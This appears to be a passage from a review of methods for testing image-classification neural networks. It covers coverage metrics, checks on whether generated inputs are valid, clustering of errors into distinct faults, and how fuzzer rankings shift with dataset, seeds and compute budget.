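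Yuan and colleagues had anticipated this and update NLC only when it increases, which makes the result depend on the order of the tests. The final value is 62.5 if the +5 and −5 inputs come first and 100 if they come last. Kim and colleagues shuffled the test sets 20 times for each of three networks. The gap between the highest and lowest NLC was 0.8% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and 7.5% to 10.4% on ImageNet. Gaps of this size would not overturn the large differences in the table of noisy copies, but they could reverse a close comparison between two tools.

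NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. It is meant to describe every layer, but the last layer contributed over 89% of the total in every case Kim and colleagues tested.

Adding up covariances can also give a more varied test suite a lower score. Suppose a suite has two inputs, on which two neurons output (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both variances are 1 and so is the covariance, so NLC is 4/4 = 1. A second suite has four inputs and produces all four combinations of 1 and −1. The variances are still 1 but the covariance is 0, so NLC falls to 2/4 = 0.5. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the outputs fill. It is 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0 for the first suite and 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1 for the second, so the more varied suite scores higher. However, the determinant takes longer to compute and doesn't fix the dependence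 on order.

Their objection to the rankings is that coverage and the ability to reveal errors are different properties. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a bug usually covers less code than a large suite that triggers none, so adversarial examples need not have higher coverage than a normal test set. The same argument limits what can be concluded from the correlations Harel-Canada and colleagues found between coverage and attack success. A suite might be valuable because it checks many kinds of ordinary input, even if few of them fail. But developers can't use this defence if they present coverage as a sign that their tool finds more errors.

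Kim and colleagues' counterexamples are modest. They created 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 network by inserting typical developer mistakes. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and slightly perturbed images with unchanged predictions exposed 46, only two more. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that such perturbed images make a weaker suite, but their set was only a tenth the size of the test set, whereas Kim and colleagues perturbed the test set itself.

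Kim and colleagues call the fuzzing experiment straightforward and properly designed. To judge coverage criteria, they recommend using a series of test suites, each containing the previous one, so that the larger suite is at least as strong by construction. They also recommend checking whether a criterion responds to suites that expose more real or inserted faults. No comprehensive benchmark of real faults in neural networks exists yet, so most such checks would have to use mutants.

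## Error counts, invalid inputs and repeated faults

If neuron coverage is a poor guide to the quality of tests, researchers can instead count the errors a tool finds. But that count may include images that aren't real errors, either because nobody can tell what they show or because they now show something else. The real errors may also be near-copies of one another, as Pei and colleagues warned when they introduced DeepXplore. Researchers can correct for both problems, though each correction depends on further choices.

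### Flagging invalid images with a generative model

In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on the same images as the network under test and used it to flag images that don't resemble the training data. SINVAD uses a VAE to generate images instead.

When the VAE reconstructs an image, it gives each pixel $i$ an expected value $\mu_i$ and a spread $\sigma_i$. If we treat the pixels as normally distributed, the image $x$ gets the score

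$$p(x) = \prod_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i\sqrt{2\pi}} \exp\left(-\frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

Suppose the VAE models the background as black, with μ = 0 and σ = 0.1, but the background pixels are actually 0.1. Each of them multiplies the score by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, compared with a perfectly black pixel, so 600 of them reduce it by a factor of about $10^{130}$. A faint grey tint that a person would barely notice can therefore make an image extremely unlikely under the VAE.

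To decide how low a score is too low, Dola and colleagues used a second dataset with different contents as examples of invalid images. For MNIST they used Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. They tried many cut-offs and kept the one with the highest F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It is high only if the check rejects few valid images and accepts few invalid ones.

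They applied the check to images from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, a tool that combines symbolic analysis of a network with ordinary test runs. The experiment covered four MNIST networks and four networks for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. On average, the VAE flagged 42% of the images as invalid. Dola and colleagues then repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a different generative model. The table gives the share of images that each model flagged for the MNIST networks:

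| Tool and type of change | VAE | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, lighting | under 1% to 94% | a high share |
| DeepXplore, one rectangle | over 90% | a high share |
| DeepXplore, dirt | under 1% | 0% |
| DLFuzz | under 1% to 46% | 100% |
| DeepConcolic | 100% | 100% |

The share of DeepXplore's images that are invalid varies with the model tested. With the lighting constraint, the VAE rejected 94% of the images for LeNet-1, 63% for LeNet-5 and less than 1% for LeNet-4.

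The two models give very different results for DLFuzz, although both separate digits from clothes almost perfectly, with an F-measure of 0.99. That task is easy, and a model that does it well may still set an arbitrary cut-off for faint noise. The method is also hard to apply to some datasets. Dola and colleagues avoided testing on CIFAR-10 because a VAE trained on it can give images of house numbers higher scores than CIFAR-10 images.

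Invalid images also affect coverage. On LeNet-1, DeepXplore's valid images covered 38.5% of the neurons and its invalid ones covered 55.8%. Across all networks, all tools and four coverage criteria, the invalid images covered at least as much as the valid ones in 72% of the comparisons. DeepConcolic inflates this figure because it produced no valid images. For the other two tools, the figure is 59%, or 38 of the 64 comparisons in the published tables.

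Distribution-aware testing builds a validity check into the search. Dola and colleagues added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective and saved only images that passed the cut-off. From 200 seeds, this version found 56 valid images for LeNet-5, compared with 3 for ordinary DeepXplore. But the same VAE guided the search and checked the results, so we don't know how many of the 56 a person would accept. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes another framework, which combines a generative model with pixel-level measures of image quality.

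### What people see in the images

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had people judge whether images were valid. An image counted as valid if a person could confidently give it a label that belongs to the task. By this definition, an odd-looking 5 is valid, and so is a 5 that has turned into a 6.

The study tested five generators: DeepXplore, DLFuzz, SINVAD, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus. Feature Perturbations changes the early layers of a generative model, while DeepJanus converts a digit into a vector drawing and moves its control points. The study used a version of DeepXplore modified to look for errors in a single network instead of disagreements between several.

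Each tool supplied 100 misclassified images for MNIST, 100 for SVHN and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which supplied none for ImageNet because it had no suitable way to generate photographs. All the digits were meant to be 5s, and all the ImageNet pictures pizzas. The 220 assessors, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, chose a class for each image or said that it didn't belong to the task. Two assessors judged each image.

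The table gives the results in percent. DAIV is the VAE check that Dola and colleagues introduced. The last column is the product of the two columns before it and estimates the share of reported errors that are real.

| Dataset | Tool | Valid, according to DAIV | Valid, according to people | Label unchanged, among valid images | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35 | 81 | 92 | 75 |
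| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 97 | 100 | 58 | 58 |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90 | 99 | 54 | 53 |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97 | 100 | 93 | 93 |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51 | 77 | 79 | 61 |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100 | 96 | 50 | 48 |
| SVHN | SINVAD | 100 | 90 | 9 | 8 |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99 | 81 | 46 | 37 |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0 | 61 | 9 | 5 |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100 | 90 | 94 | 85 |
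| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100 | 60 | 83 | 50 |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Changed labels are a bigger problem than unrecognisable images on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. People judged 90% of SINVAD's SVHN images valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. The search rewards any change that moves the network's prediction away from 5, and a generative model can do that by drawing a different digit. The network may then be right, and the mistake is in the oracle, which still expects a 5. Averaged over the five tools, only 38% of the valid SVHN images kept their label.

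On SVHN, the two assessors agreed about validity for only 68% to 76% of the images, depending on the tool. Riccio and Tonella left out the rest, which were probably the hardest to recognise, so the true share of valid images may be lower than the share in the table. SINVAD's 60% on ImageNet is based on only ten images.

Neither this study nor the one by Dola and colleagues tested FGSM or DeepHunter, so neither shows how well DeepHunter's pixel rule prevents invalid images. The only figure we have for DeepHunter is its developers' best case of 98%.

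### Valid images that don't resemble the training data

An image can differ from all the training data and still have an obvious label. DeepJanus turned colour photographs of house numbers into black-and-white outlines. The VAE check rejected them all, but of the outlines on which people agreed, they could read 61%. A similar filter might discard the left-hand roads in Foretellix's example, even though a tester would want to try them.

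The results for DeepXplore on MNIST are worse for the automatic check. Both assessors agreed on 93 of its images:

| | People: valid | People: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| DAIV: valid | 10 | 18 |
| DAIV: invalid | 65 | 0 |

The check rejected 65 readable digits and accepted all 18 unreadable images. Using it as a filter would have raised the share of invalid images from 19% (18 of 93) to 64% (18 of 28). Riccio and Tonella attribute the rejections to DeepXplore often lightening the background, which is black in MNIST digits. They also found that DeepXplore turned some digit images almost completely white or black. A nearly uniform image is easy for a VAE to reconstruct, which may be why some unreadable images passed.

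They also tested SelfOracle, a check that needs no second dataset. It measures how badly a VAE reconstructs each training image, fits a curve to those errors, and sets the cut-off to reject very few ordinary images. SelfOracle's verdicts matched people's judgements more often than DAIV's did, by about seven percentage points, but it also accepted the 18 unreadable images. Overall, the automatic checks matched people's judgements 78% of the time. On ImageNet, both checks accepted every image, including the SINVAD pictures that people rejected.

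Dola and colleagues' VAE probably overstated how many of DLFuzz's images are invalid, although the human study used different images. The VAE flagged between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's images for the three LeNets as invalid. In the human study, people accepted all of DLFuzz's MNIST images on which they agreed.

Dola and colleagues have a reasonable reply to the objection. Developers can't expect a network to be accurate on inputs far from its training data, and they could use a detector to reject such inputs before they reach the network. It then makes sense to test the network only on inputs the detector accepts, and to test the detector separately on a wider range. If the finished product has no such detector, the network will have to classify unusual inputs, so testers have good reason to include them.

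### How the ranking changes when people check the errors

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared three kinds of image generator under the same search method: VAEs, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that builds an image by removing noise in steps. The search, a genetic algorithm, changed the latent codes until the classifier made a mistake or 250 rounds had passed. Each generator started with 100 seeds, and the search used only those the classifier classified correctly.

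The benchmark involved 364 assessors, again with two per image. The table gives error counts from runs with the larger of two mutation sizes. "Valid" means both assessors gave the image a class, and "real" means the image also kept its original label.

| Task | VAE: errors / valid / real | GAN: errors / valid / real | Diffusion: errors / valid / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
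| SVHN | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bears | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizzas | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

On SVHN, the diffusion model found the most errors and the fewest real ones. On the pizza task, the GAN led by 26 errors, but the diffusion model had 19 more real errors. A study that stopped at the first count would have picked the wrong generator for both tasks, assuming that the tester wanted real errors. On CIFAR-10 and the teddy bears, the diffusion model led on all three counts. (The paper's text says that diffusion models preserved up to 32 times as many labels as GANs on CIFAR-10. Its table gives 37 against 5, or about seven times as many.)

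The benchmark gave each search the same number of rounds, not the same running time. The diffusion model took about a second to produce an MNIST image, and the other two took less than a millisecond.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger mutations reduce validity or change more labels across all the generators. For the diffusion model on SVHN, however, the larger mutations raised the error count from 66 to 95 but lowered the number of real errors from 15 to 4, so a tester who chose the mutation size by error count would have found fewer real errors.

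People still need to review inputs that pass automatic screening. In the truncation study by Merabishvili and colleagues, people rejected MNIST failures that had already passed checks on the classifier's confidence and on similarity to the starting image.

### Grouping errors into distinct faults

A thousand real errors may reveal only one weakness. In an extreme case, DLFuzz produced thousands of failures from a single LeNet-4 seed, all with the same wrong label. In ordinary software, a tester would trace such failures to the faulty line of code and count them as one fault. A neural network has no such line, so researchers need another way to decide which errors have the same underlying weakness.

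Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, group similar errors and treat each group as one fault:

1. They run the network on its training and test images and collect every image it misclassifies.
2. They pass these images through VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, and record 512 features for each one.
3. They add two more values, the image's correct class and the class that the network predicted.
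4. They compress the 514 values to fewer dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar items close together.
5. They run HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups of points. It treats points in sparse regions as noise, and they discard those images.
6. They try different settings, score the resulting groups, and keep the best version.

The number of distinct faults a test set finds is then the number of clusters its errors fall into. If 20 of its 30 errors fall into one cluster and the other ten into a second, it has found two faults.

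One of the scores in the last step is the Silhouette score, which compares distances within and between clusters. For an image with average distance $a$ to the rest of its own cluster and $b$ to the nearest other cluster, it is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

With a = 1 and b = 4, the score is 0.75. A score near 1 means the image fits its cluster well, and a negative score suggests it belongs in another one. The average scores in the study are between 0.64 and 0.75. A second score, DBCV, measures whether clusters are dense and separated by sparse regions. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also looked at heatmaps of the features to see whether the images in a cluster shared a pattern.

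The method sorted the errors into 85 clusters for LeNet-5 on MNIST, 187 for a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10 and 177 for ResNet-20. The networks were weaker than usual. This LeNet-5 labelled only 87.85% of the test digits correctly, so it made 1,215 mistakes. A version with 99% accuracy would make about 100, which would leave far fewer errors to cluster.

### Checking the clusters by retraining

If the images in a cluster share a cause, retraining the network on some of them should improve its accuracy on the others. Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested this on the ten largest clusters for each of the two CIFAR-10 networks. They retrained the network on its original training data plus 85% of one cluster, then measured its accuracy on the remaining 15% and on the other clusters. They repeated this five times per cluster with different random splits.

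| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 66.6% | 27.7% |
| ResNet-20 | 69.0% | 29.8% |

The original networks scored 0% on all these images because the clusters contain only images they misclassified. The gap of about 39 percentage points is good evidence that the clusters are useful groupings, but weaker evidence that the errors in each cluster have exactly one cause. Images in a cluster have similar VGG-16 features and may share a correct label, so training on most of them would probably help with the rest even if the network had misclassified them for several reasons.

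The gains on other clusters are harder to interpret. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that repairing one fault may partly repair related ones. Retraining alone can also change borderline predictions, and here any change could only help. The check covers ten of 187 clusters for one network and ten of 177 for the other, and small clusters may be less coherent than the largest.

### Diversity, coverage and the number of faults

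With a way to count faults, Aghababaeyan and colleagues could ask which properties of a test set predict that number. One candidate was geometric diversity, which measures how far the images spread out in VGG-16's feature space:

$$G(S) = \det(V_S V_S^\top)$$

Each row of $V_S$ holds the features of one image in the test set $S$. For two images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the determinant is 1. For (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which are more alike, it is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. For two identical images, it is 0. Unlike neuron coverage, this measure doesn't require running the network under test.

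They drew 60 random test sets of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and computed the rank correlation between each measure and the number of clusters found. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two put the test sets in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The table covers four combinations of network and dataset, with five sizes each, which makes 20 correlations per measure:

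| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0 of 20 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0 of 20 |
| Neuron coverage | −0.22 | 0.29 | 4 of 20 |
| k-multisection coverage | −0.13 | 0.36 | 4 of 20 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | −0.30 | 0.32 | 6 of 20 |

Geometric diversity is the most consistent measure, but its correlations are weak. Even a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the ranking (0.39²). Random test sets of the same size don't differ much in diversity, which may keep the correlations low. The test sets also contained only ordinary images, so the results don't show how well diversity would predict the faults found by DeepXplore or DeepHunter.

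Geometric diversity and the fault clusters both rely on VGG-16's features, so a diverse test set might cover more fault clusters simply because it covers more clusters of any kind. To check this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered the entire test set, including correctly predicted inputs, for two networks. Test sets that covered more of these general clusters did not find significantly more fault clusters. This makes that explanation less likely, but the two measures are still not independent.

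The advantage of diversity also depends on counting clusters of errors. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the plain share of misclassified images. The paper attributes this to the many repeated errors, which is plausible, but it means the main result is only as reliable as the clustering.

### What the number of clusters depends on

Several settings affect the fault count. HDBSCAN needs a minimum cluster size, so a separate group of ten similar errors counts as a fault when the minimum is five and as noise when it is 15. In UMAP, the tester chooses how many neighbours each image has and how tightly the images may pack together, and both choices can merge or split groups. The Silhouette and DBCV scores help to find well-separated clusters, but two clusterings with good scores can have different numbers of clusters.

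The clusters also depend on the choice of features. VGG-16 was trained on photographs, so its features may not capture small differences in pen strokes that determine how a digit classifier labels a 4. The effect of the two class values depends on how the tester scales them. If they have a lot of weight, the clusters will mostly reflect which classes the network confuses.

Discarding noise is harmless when it affects few images, as with LeNet-5 on MNIST, where it removed 58 of the 1,215 test errors. It could be unfair in a comparison of tools, because 50 near-copies of one failure form a dense group that counts as a fault, while 50 unrelated failures may be isolated points that all count as noise.

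To compare two tools, a tester should pool their valid errors and cluster them with one set of features and settings. If the tester clusters each tool's errors separately, a difference in the number of clusters may come from the settings. Repeating the analysis with several minimum cluster sizes would show whether the ranking is stable.

For ADAPT, Lee and colleagues counted distinct pairs of seed and wrong label, which avoids these settings. But a single weakness that affects 50 seeds then counts at least 50 times.

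### An invented comparison of two tools

The numbers in this example are invented. Two tools test the same network, people check every error, and the tester clusters all the valid errors together:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 1,000 | 400 |
| Valid errors | 600 (60%) | 380 (95%) |
| Clusters | 50 | 120 |
| Valid errors per cluster | 12 | 3.2 |

Tool A leads on the first two counts and tool B on the third. A has 2.5 times as many errors as B, but B has 2.4 times as many clusters, so a paper that reported only one of these measures could make either tool look better. B is the better choice for finding as many different weaknesses as possible. It also takes less work to check, because with two people judging each image, B's errors need 800 judgements and A's need 2,000.

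The result could also change with the share of valid images whose label has changed, or with the minimum cluster size. If half of A's valid images have changed their label but only 5% of B's have, A has 300 real errors and B has 361, so B leads even before clustering. If instead a larger minimum cluster size leaves A with 40 clusters and B with 35, because many of B's clusters were small, A leads on all three counts with the same images.

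The totals also don't show how many faults both tools find. If 45 of A's 50 clusters are among B's 120, running A after B adds only five new faults. If none are, it adds 50, and a tester who has the resources to run both tools should do so.

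## How rankings change with dataset, seeds and budget

*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared AdvGAN with DeepHunter, DeepFault and SINVAD. On MNIST, AdvGAN made the network fail on 99.1% of the seeds, the highest share of the four tools. On ImageNet, its share was 32%, the lowest of the four, so the best tool by this measure depended on the dataset.

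### Four generators on three datasets

Mzoughi and colleagues paired LeNet-5 with MNIST, VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, and EfficientNetB3, a newer and more complex network, with ImageNet. For each pair, they drew ten separate groups of 100 correctly classified test images and ran every tool with its default settings on every group. They ran DeepHunter with all six coverage criteria and DeepFault with all three scoring formulas, and averaged the results.

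They count errors in two ways, per seed and per output. The defect detection rate (DDR) is the share of seeds for which a tool finds at least one failure. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of generated images that the network gets wrong:

$$DDR = \frac{\text{seeds with at least one failure}}{\text{all seeds}} \qquad ASR = \frac{\text{misclassified outputs}}{\text{all outputs}}$$

If a tool makes ten images from each of 100 seeds, and 70 of the seeds yield exactly one failing image and the other 30 yield none, the DDR is 70% and the ASR is 7%.

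LPIPS, their measure of naturalness, compares each generated image with its seed using features from AlexNet, an older image classifier. A lower score means the two look more alike. Perturbation magnitude measures how far the pixel values moved. They report its average and standard deviation, and treat the latter as a sign of diversity. They also timed each tool on ten seeds.

| Dataset | Tool | DDR | ASR | LPIPS | Magnitude (standard deviation) | Seconds per image |
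|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | AdvGAN | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.12 | 3.83 (0.52) | 15.6 |
| MNIST | SINVAD | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.29 | 9.41 (1.45) | 57.6 |
| MNIST | DeepHunter | 71.4% | 38.2% | 0.45 | 2.50 (0.64) | 2.15 |
| MNIST | DeepFault | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.17 | 0.13 (0.017) | 0.178 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFault | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.61 | 7.85 (0.51) | 0.974 |
| CIFAR-10 | AdvGAN | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.29 | 5.34 (0.72) | 25.2 |
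| CIFAR-10 | DeepHunter | 72.0% | 6.0% | 0.23 | 4.47 (1.81) | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | SINVAD | 52.3% | 80.2% | 0.56 | 28.75 (4.93) | 87.0 |
| ImageNet | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 0.94 | infinite (0) | 540 |
| ImageNet | DeepFault | 42.6% | 42.6% | 0.44 | 5.79 (0.3) | 743 |
| ImageNet | DeepHunter | 34.0% | 2.3% | 0.22 | 12.26 (4.56) | 1,080 |
| ImageNet | AdvGAN | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.30 | 1.28 (0.1) | 60 |

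SINVAD's 100% on ImageNet is meaningless because its autoencoder couldn't handle the larger pictures and produced invalid images, some of them plain black. Excluding SINVAD, DeepFault leads on ImageNet, as it does on CIFAR-10, but it comes last on MNIST by a wide margin.

Mzoughi and colleagues suggest that DeepFault's way of targeting neurons doesn't suit a dataset as simple as MNIST. Alternatively, its default settings may have left the digits almost unchanged, since it moved the MNIST pixels by only 0.13 on average, while the other tools moved them by 2.50 or more. A larger step might have changed its rank.

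The study also can't separate the effect of the dataset from that of the network, because each dataset is tested with its own network. Separating them would require running the tools on several networks per dataset.

The naturalness ranking also changes with the dataset. DeepHunter's images are the furthest from their seeds on MNIST and the closest on the other two datasets. Mzoughi and colleagues report that higher error rates tend to go with less natural images, but AdvGAN on MNIST has both the highest error rate and the best LPIPS score.

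The standard deviation is a poor measure of diversity for the same reason as the pixel distance in the DeepXplore paper. A tool that darkens every picture by a different amount scores high, while one that applies blur, noise and rotation at equal strength scores near zero.

Nobody checked the labels by eye either. In Riccio and Tonella's human study, only 58% of the MNIST errors SINVAD reported were real. At that rate, SINVAD's 89% here would fall to about 52%, below DeepHunter's 71.4%, though DeepHunter's figure would fall too, by an unknown amount.

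### Errors per seed and errors per output

On CIFAR-10, the ranking of DeepHunter and SINVAD depends on the measure. DeepHunter broke more seeds (72.0% against 52.3%), but a far smaller share of its images failed (6.0% against 80.2%).

The two rates also show roughly how many images DeepHunter made. If 72 of 100 CIFAR-10 seeds failed, there were at least 72 misclassified images, and if these were 6% of the total, DeepHunter made at least 1,200 images, or 12 per seed. The same calculation gives about two per seed on MNIST and 15 on ImageNet. With only one image per seed, DeepHunter would probably have caused failures on closer to 6% of the CIFAR-10 seeds than 72%.

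SINVAD shows the opposite pattern, with an ASR higher than its DDR. This can't happen when a tool makes the same number of images from every seed, so SINVAD must have made more images from the seeds it could break. Its ASR therefore overstates how often it succeeds on a new seed.

### DeepHunter's results from 4% to 61%

Li, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, compared DeepHunter with TensorFuzz, DeepSmartFuzzer and their own tool, DeepSearch. DeepSmartFuzzer uses a tree search to decide which part of an image to change and how. DeepSearch uses an evolutionary algorithm to raise three coverage criteria at once. Each run started from 1,024 images, and the table gives the share of misclassified results:

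| Network and dataset | DeepSearch | DeepSmartFuzzer | DeepHunter | TensorFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 8.4% | 8.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% |
| LeNet-4, MNIST | 7.2% | 7.0% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 66.0% | 61.4% | 60.7% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 53.4% | 51.9% | 49.5% | 47.0% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 52.2% | 50.5% | 49.3% | 48.4% |

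DeepHunter's lowest figure, 4.2%, comes from LeNet-5 and its highest, 61.4%, from CIFAR-CNN, a 20-layer network that labels only 77.68% of test images correctly. Li and colleagues don't mention limiting the seeds to correctly classified images. If they didn't limit them, the network misclassified about 229 of the 1,024 CIFAR-10 images before any tool changed them, which would explain some of the 61.4% but not most of it.

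DeepHunter ranks first on LeNet-1 and third on the other five networks. Its lead on LeNet-1 depends on the choice of coverage criterion. The percentages for DeepHunter, DeepSmartFuzzer and TensorFuzz use whichever of three criteria found the most errors. On LeNet-1, DeepHunter found 101 errors with k-multisection coverage, 76 with strong neuron activation coverage and 61 with boundary coverage. DeepSearch found 87, so DeepHunter would have ranked below it with either of the last two criteria. Li and colleagues also point out that DeepHunter's shifts and rotations can change what an image means, whereas DeepSearch changes only contrast, blur and brightness.

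The tools differed much more in coverage than in error rate. On VGG-16, DeepSmartFuzzer reached 48.4% k-multisection coverage and DeepHunter 41.1%, but their error rates differed by only 2.4 percentage points.

The two studies' results differ most on the easiest case, LeNet-5 with MNIST. DeepHunter produced errors from 71.4% of the seed images in the experiment by Mzoughi and colleagues and 4.2% in the one by Li and colleagues, a 17-fold difference for the same tool, network design and dataset. On CIFAR-10 the figures are closer, at 72.0% and 61.4%, even though the studies used different networks. A new tool that produced errors from half the MNIST seeds would score far below DeepHunter by the first study's figures and far above it by the second's, so developers have to run a baseline themselves instead of copying its score from an earlier paper.

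### How many of the seeds a fuzzer uses

Experimenters usually give a fuzzer a random subset of the test images as seeds. *FuzzInsight* instead uses every correctly classified test image, from 7,400 images for CIFAR-100 (the 100-class version of CIFAR) to 24,166 for SVHN. It then measures seed queue utilisation, the share of these seeds that led to at least one failure.

One paper compares the selection rules of DeepHunter and TensorFuzz with a new one, Equalized Sampling, which skips a seed once the fuzzer has mutated it and its descendants more than 100 times. DeepHunter's rule counts mutations separately for each image in the pool, so a seed and its ten surviving descendants together get many more mutations than a seed with no descendants, even though each descendant's count is low.

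Across four datasets, with 15,000 iterations per run, average utilisation was 77.58% for Equalized Sampling, 64.61% for DeepHunter's rule and 6.99% for TensorFuzz's. Equalized Sampling's lead over DeepHunter depends on the dataset. It led by 83.10% to 65.00% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, but only by 48.82% to 48.10% on SVHN.

*FuzzInsight* attributes the SVHN result to seeds that fail to trigger new coverage. The budget may also matter. If each iteration takes one image from the pool, 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62% of 24,166 seeds, regardless of how the seeds are selected. With 500 seeds, as in Xie and colleagues' LeNet-4 experiment, the same budget would allow an average of 30 iterations per seed. Any report of a fuzzer's results should therefore give both the number of seeds and the number of iterations.

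Utilisation is an imperfect measure of fairness between seeds because it counts a seed as unused if its mutations never caused a failure, however many times the fuzzer mutated it. A robust network therefore lowers the score even if the selection rule treats every seed alike.

Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues (2026), in *AdapFuzzer*, take the opposite approach to seeds. They use a queue of only 100, chosen to differ from one another in their deep features, because they expect varied seeds to exercise more of the network. This saves time but makes the result depend on which 100 images the selection method picks.

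The choice of coverage criterion had a much larger effect on running time than on the results. The cheapest criterion in *FuzzInsight* is latent space class dispersion (LSCD), which measures how far an image's features in the final layer lie from the average for its class. These are the times for 15,000 iterations:

| Guidance | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | Average over four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSCD | 112 minutes | 126 minutes | about 2 hours |
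| Neuron coverage | 184 minutes | 2,406 minutes | about 19 hours |
| k-multisection coverage | not given here | 9,354 minutes | about 52 hours |

On CIFAR-100, the slowest run took six and a half days. Testing guided by k-multisection coverage reached 75.83% k-multisection coverage, while testing guided by LSCD reached 79.83% on the same measure in about two hours. Retraining on the failures helped by similar amounts under every criterion.

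That is a good reason to prefer the faster criteria, but the study compares time with coverage and retraining, not with distinct faults. It leaves sorting failures by type of fault to future work, so a slow criterion could still find faults that a fast one misses.

### What an equal budget means

Experimenters often say they gave every tool the same budget, but this means little unless they name the unit. Suppose tool A applies quick transformations. It makes 100 images a minute and 20 per seed, runs the model once for each image, and 6% of its images fail. Tool B draws images with a large generative model. It makes five images a minute and one per seed, runs the model four times for each image, and 48% of its images fail. Tool A then produces more failing images per minute and per seed, while tool B produces more per image generated and per model run.

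| Equal budget | Tool A | Tool B | Suits a tester who |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seeds | 60 seeds broken | 48 seeds broken | has few labelled images |
| 1,000 outputs | 60 errors | 480 errors | pays people to check every image |
| 1,000 model queries | 60 errors | 120 errors | pays for each call to the model |
| 60 minutes | 360 errors | 144 errors | has limited machine time |

The table assumes that 60 of the 100 seeds produced all of tool A's 120 errors. Neither tool changes between rows. A developer promoting tool B could truthfully report equal outputs without mentioning time.

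The same thing happens with real measurements. Mzoughi and colleagues gave each tool equal numbers of seeds. Multiplying the seeds a tool could process in an hour by its DDR gives a rough estimate of how many it would break in that time, if their timings are per seed and the speed stays constant:

| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 1,196 | 56 | 1 |
| DeepFault | 202 | 3,326 | 2 |
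| AdvGAN | 229 | 120 | 19 |
| SINVAD | 56 | 22 | invalid images |

When all methods get the same amount of time, DeepHunter moves from third place to first on MNIST, and AdvGAN moves from last to first on ImageNet. DeepFault still leads on CIFAR-10.

Even these estimates depend on the number of seeds. AdvGAN needs only one pass per image, which shouldn't take 15.6 seconds for an MNIST digit, so most of that time is probably training, spread over the ten seeds in the timing test. With 1,000 seeds, the training time per seed would be a hundredth as long. A fair report gives the set-up time and the time per image separately.

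Li and colleagues fixed the number of starting images in their comparison, but running times varied widely between tools. DeepHunter and TensorFuzz were the fastest, while one version of DeepSearch needed nearly 800 minutes on VGG-19. DeepSearch led DeepHunter by about three percentage points on that network, but this lead might disappear if DeepHunter ran for as long.

Plotting errors against time or queries avoids having to choose one stopping point. If the curves cross, readers can see which tool is better for short runs and which for long ones.

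### Repeated runs

Most generators make random choices, so a second run can give a different count. Mzoughi and colleagues consider it essential to run such tools several times and use a statistical test. Klees, Ruef and colleagues gave similar advice about ordinary fuzzers in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018).

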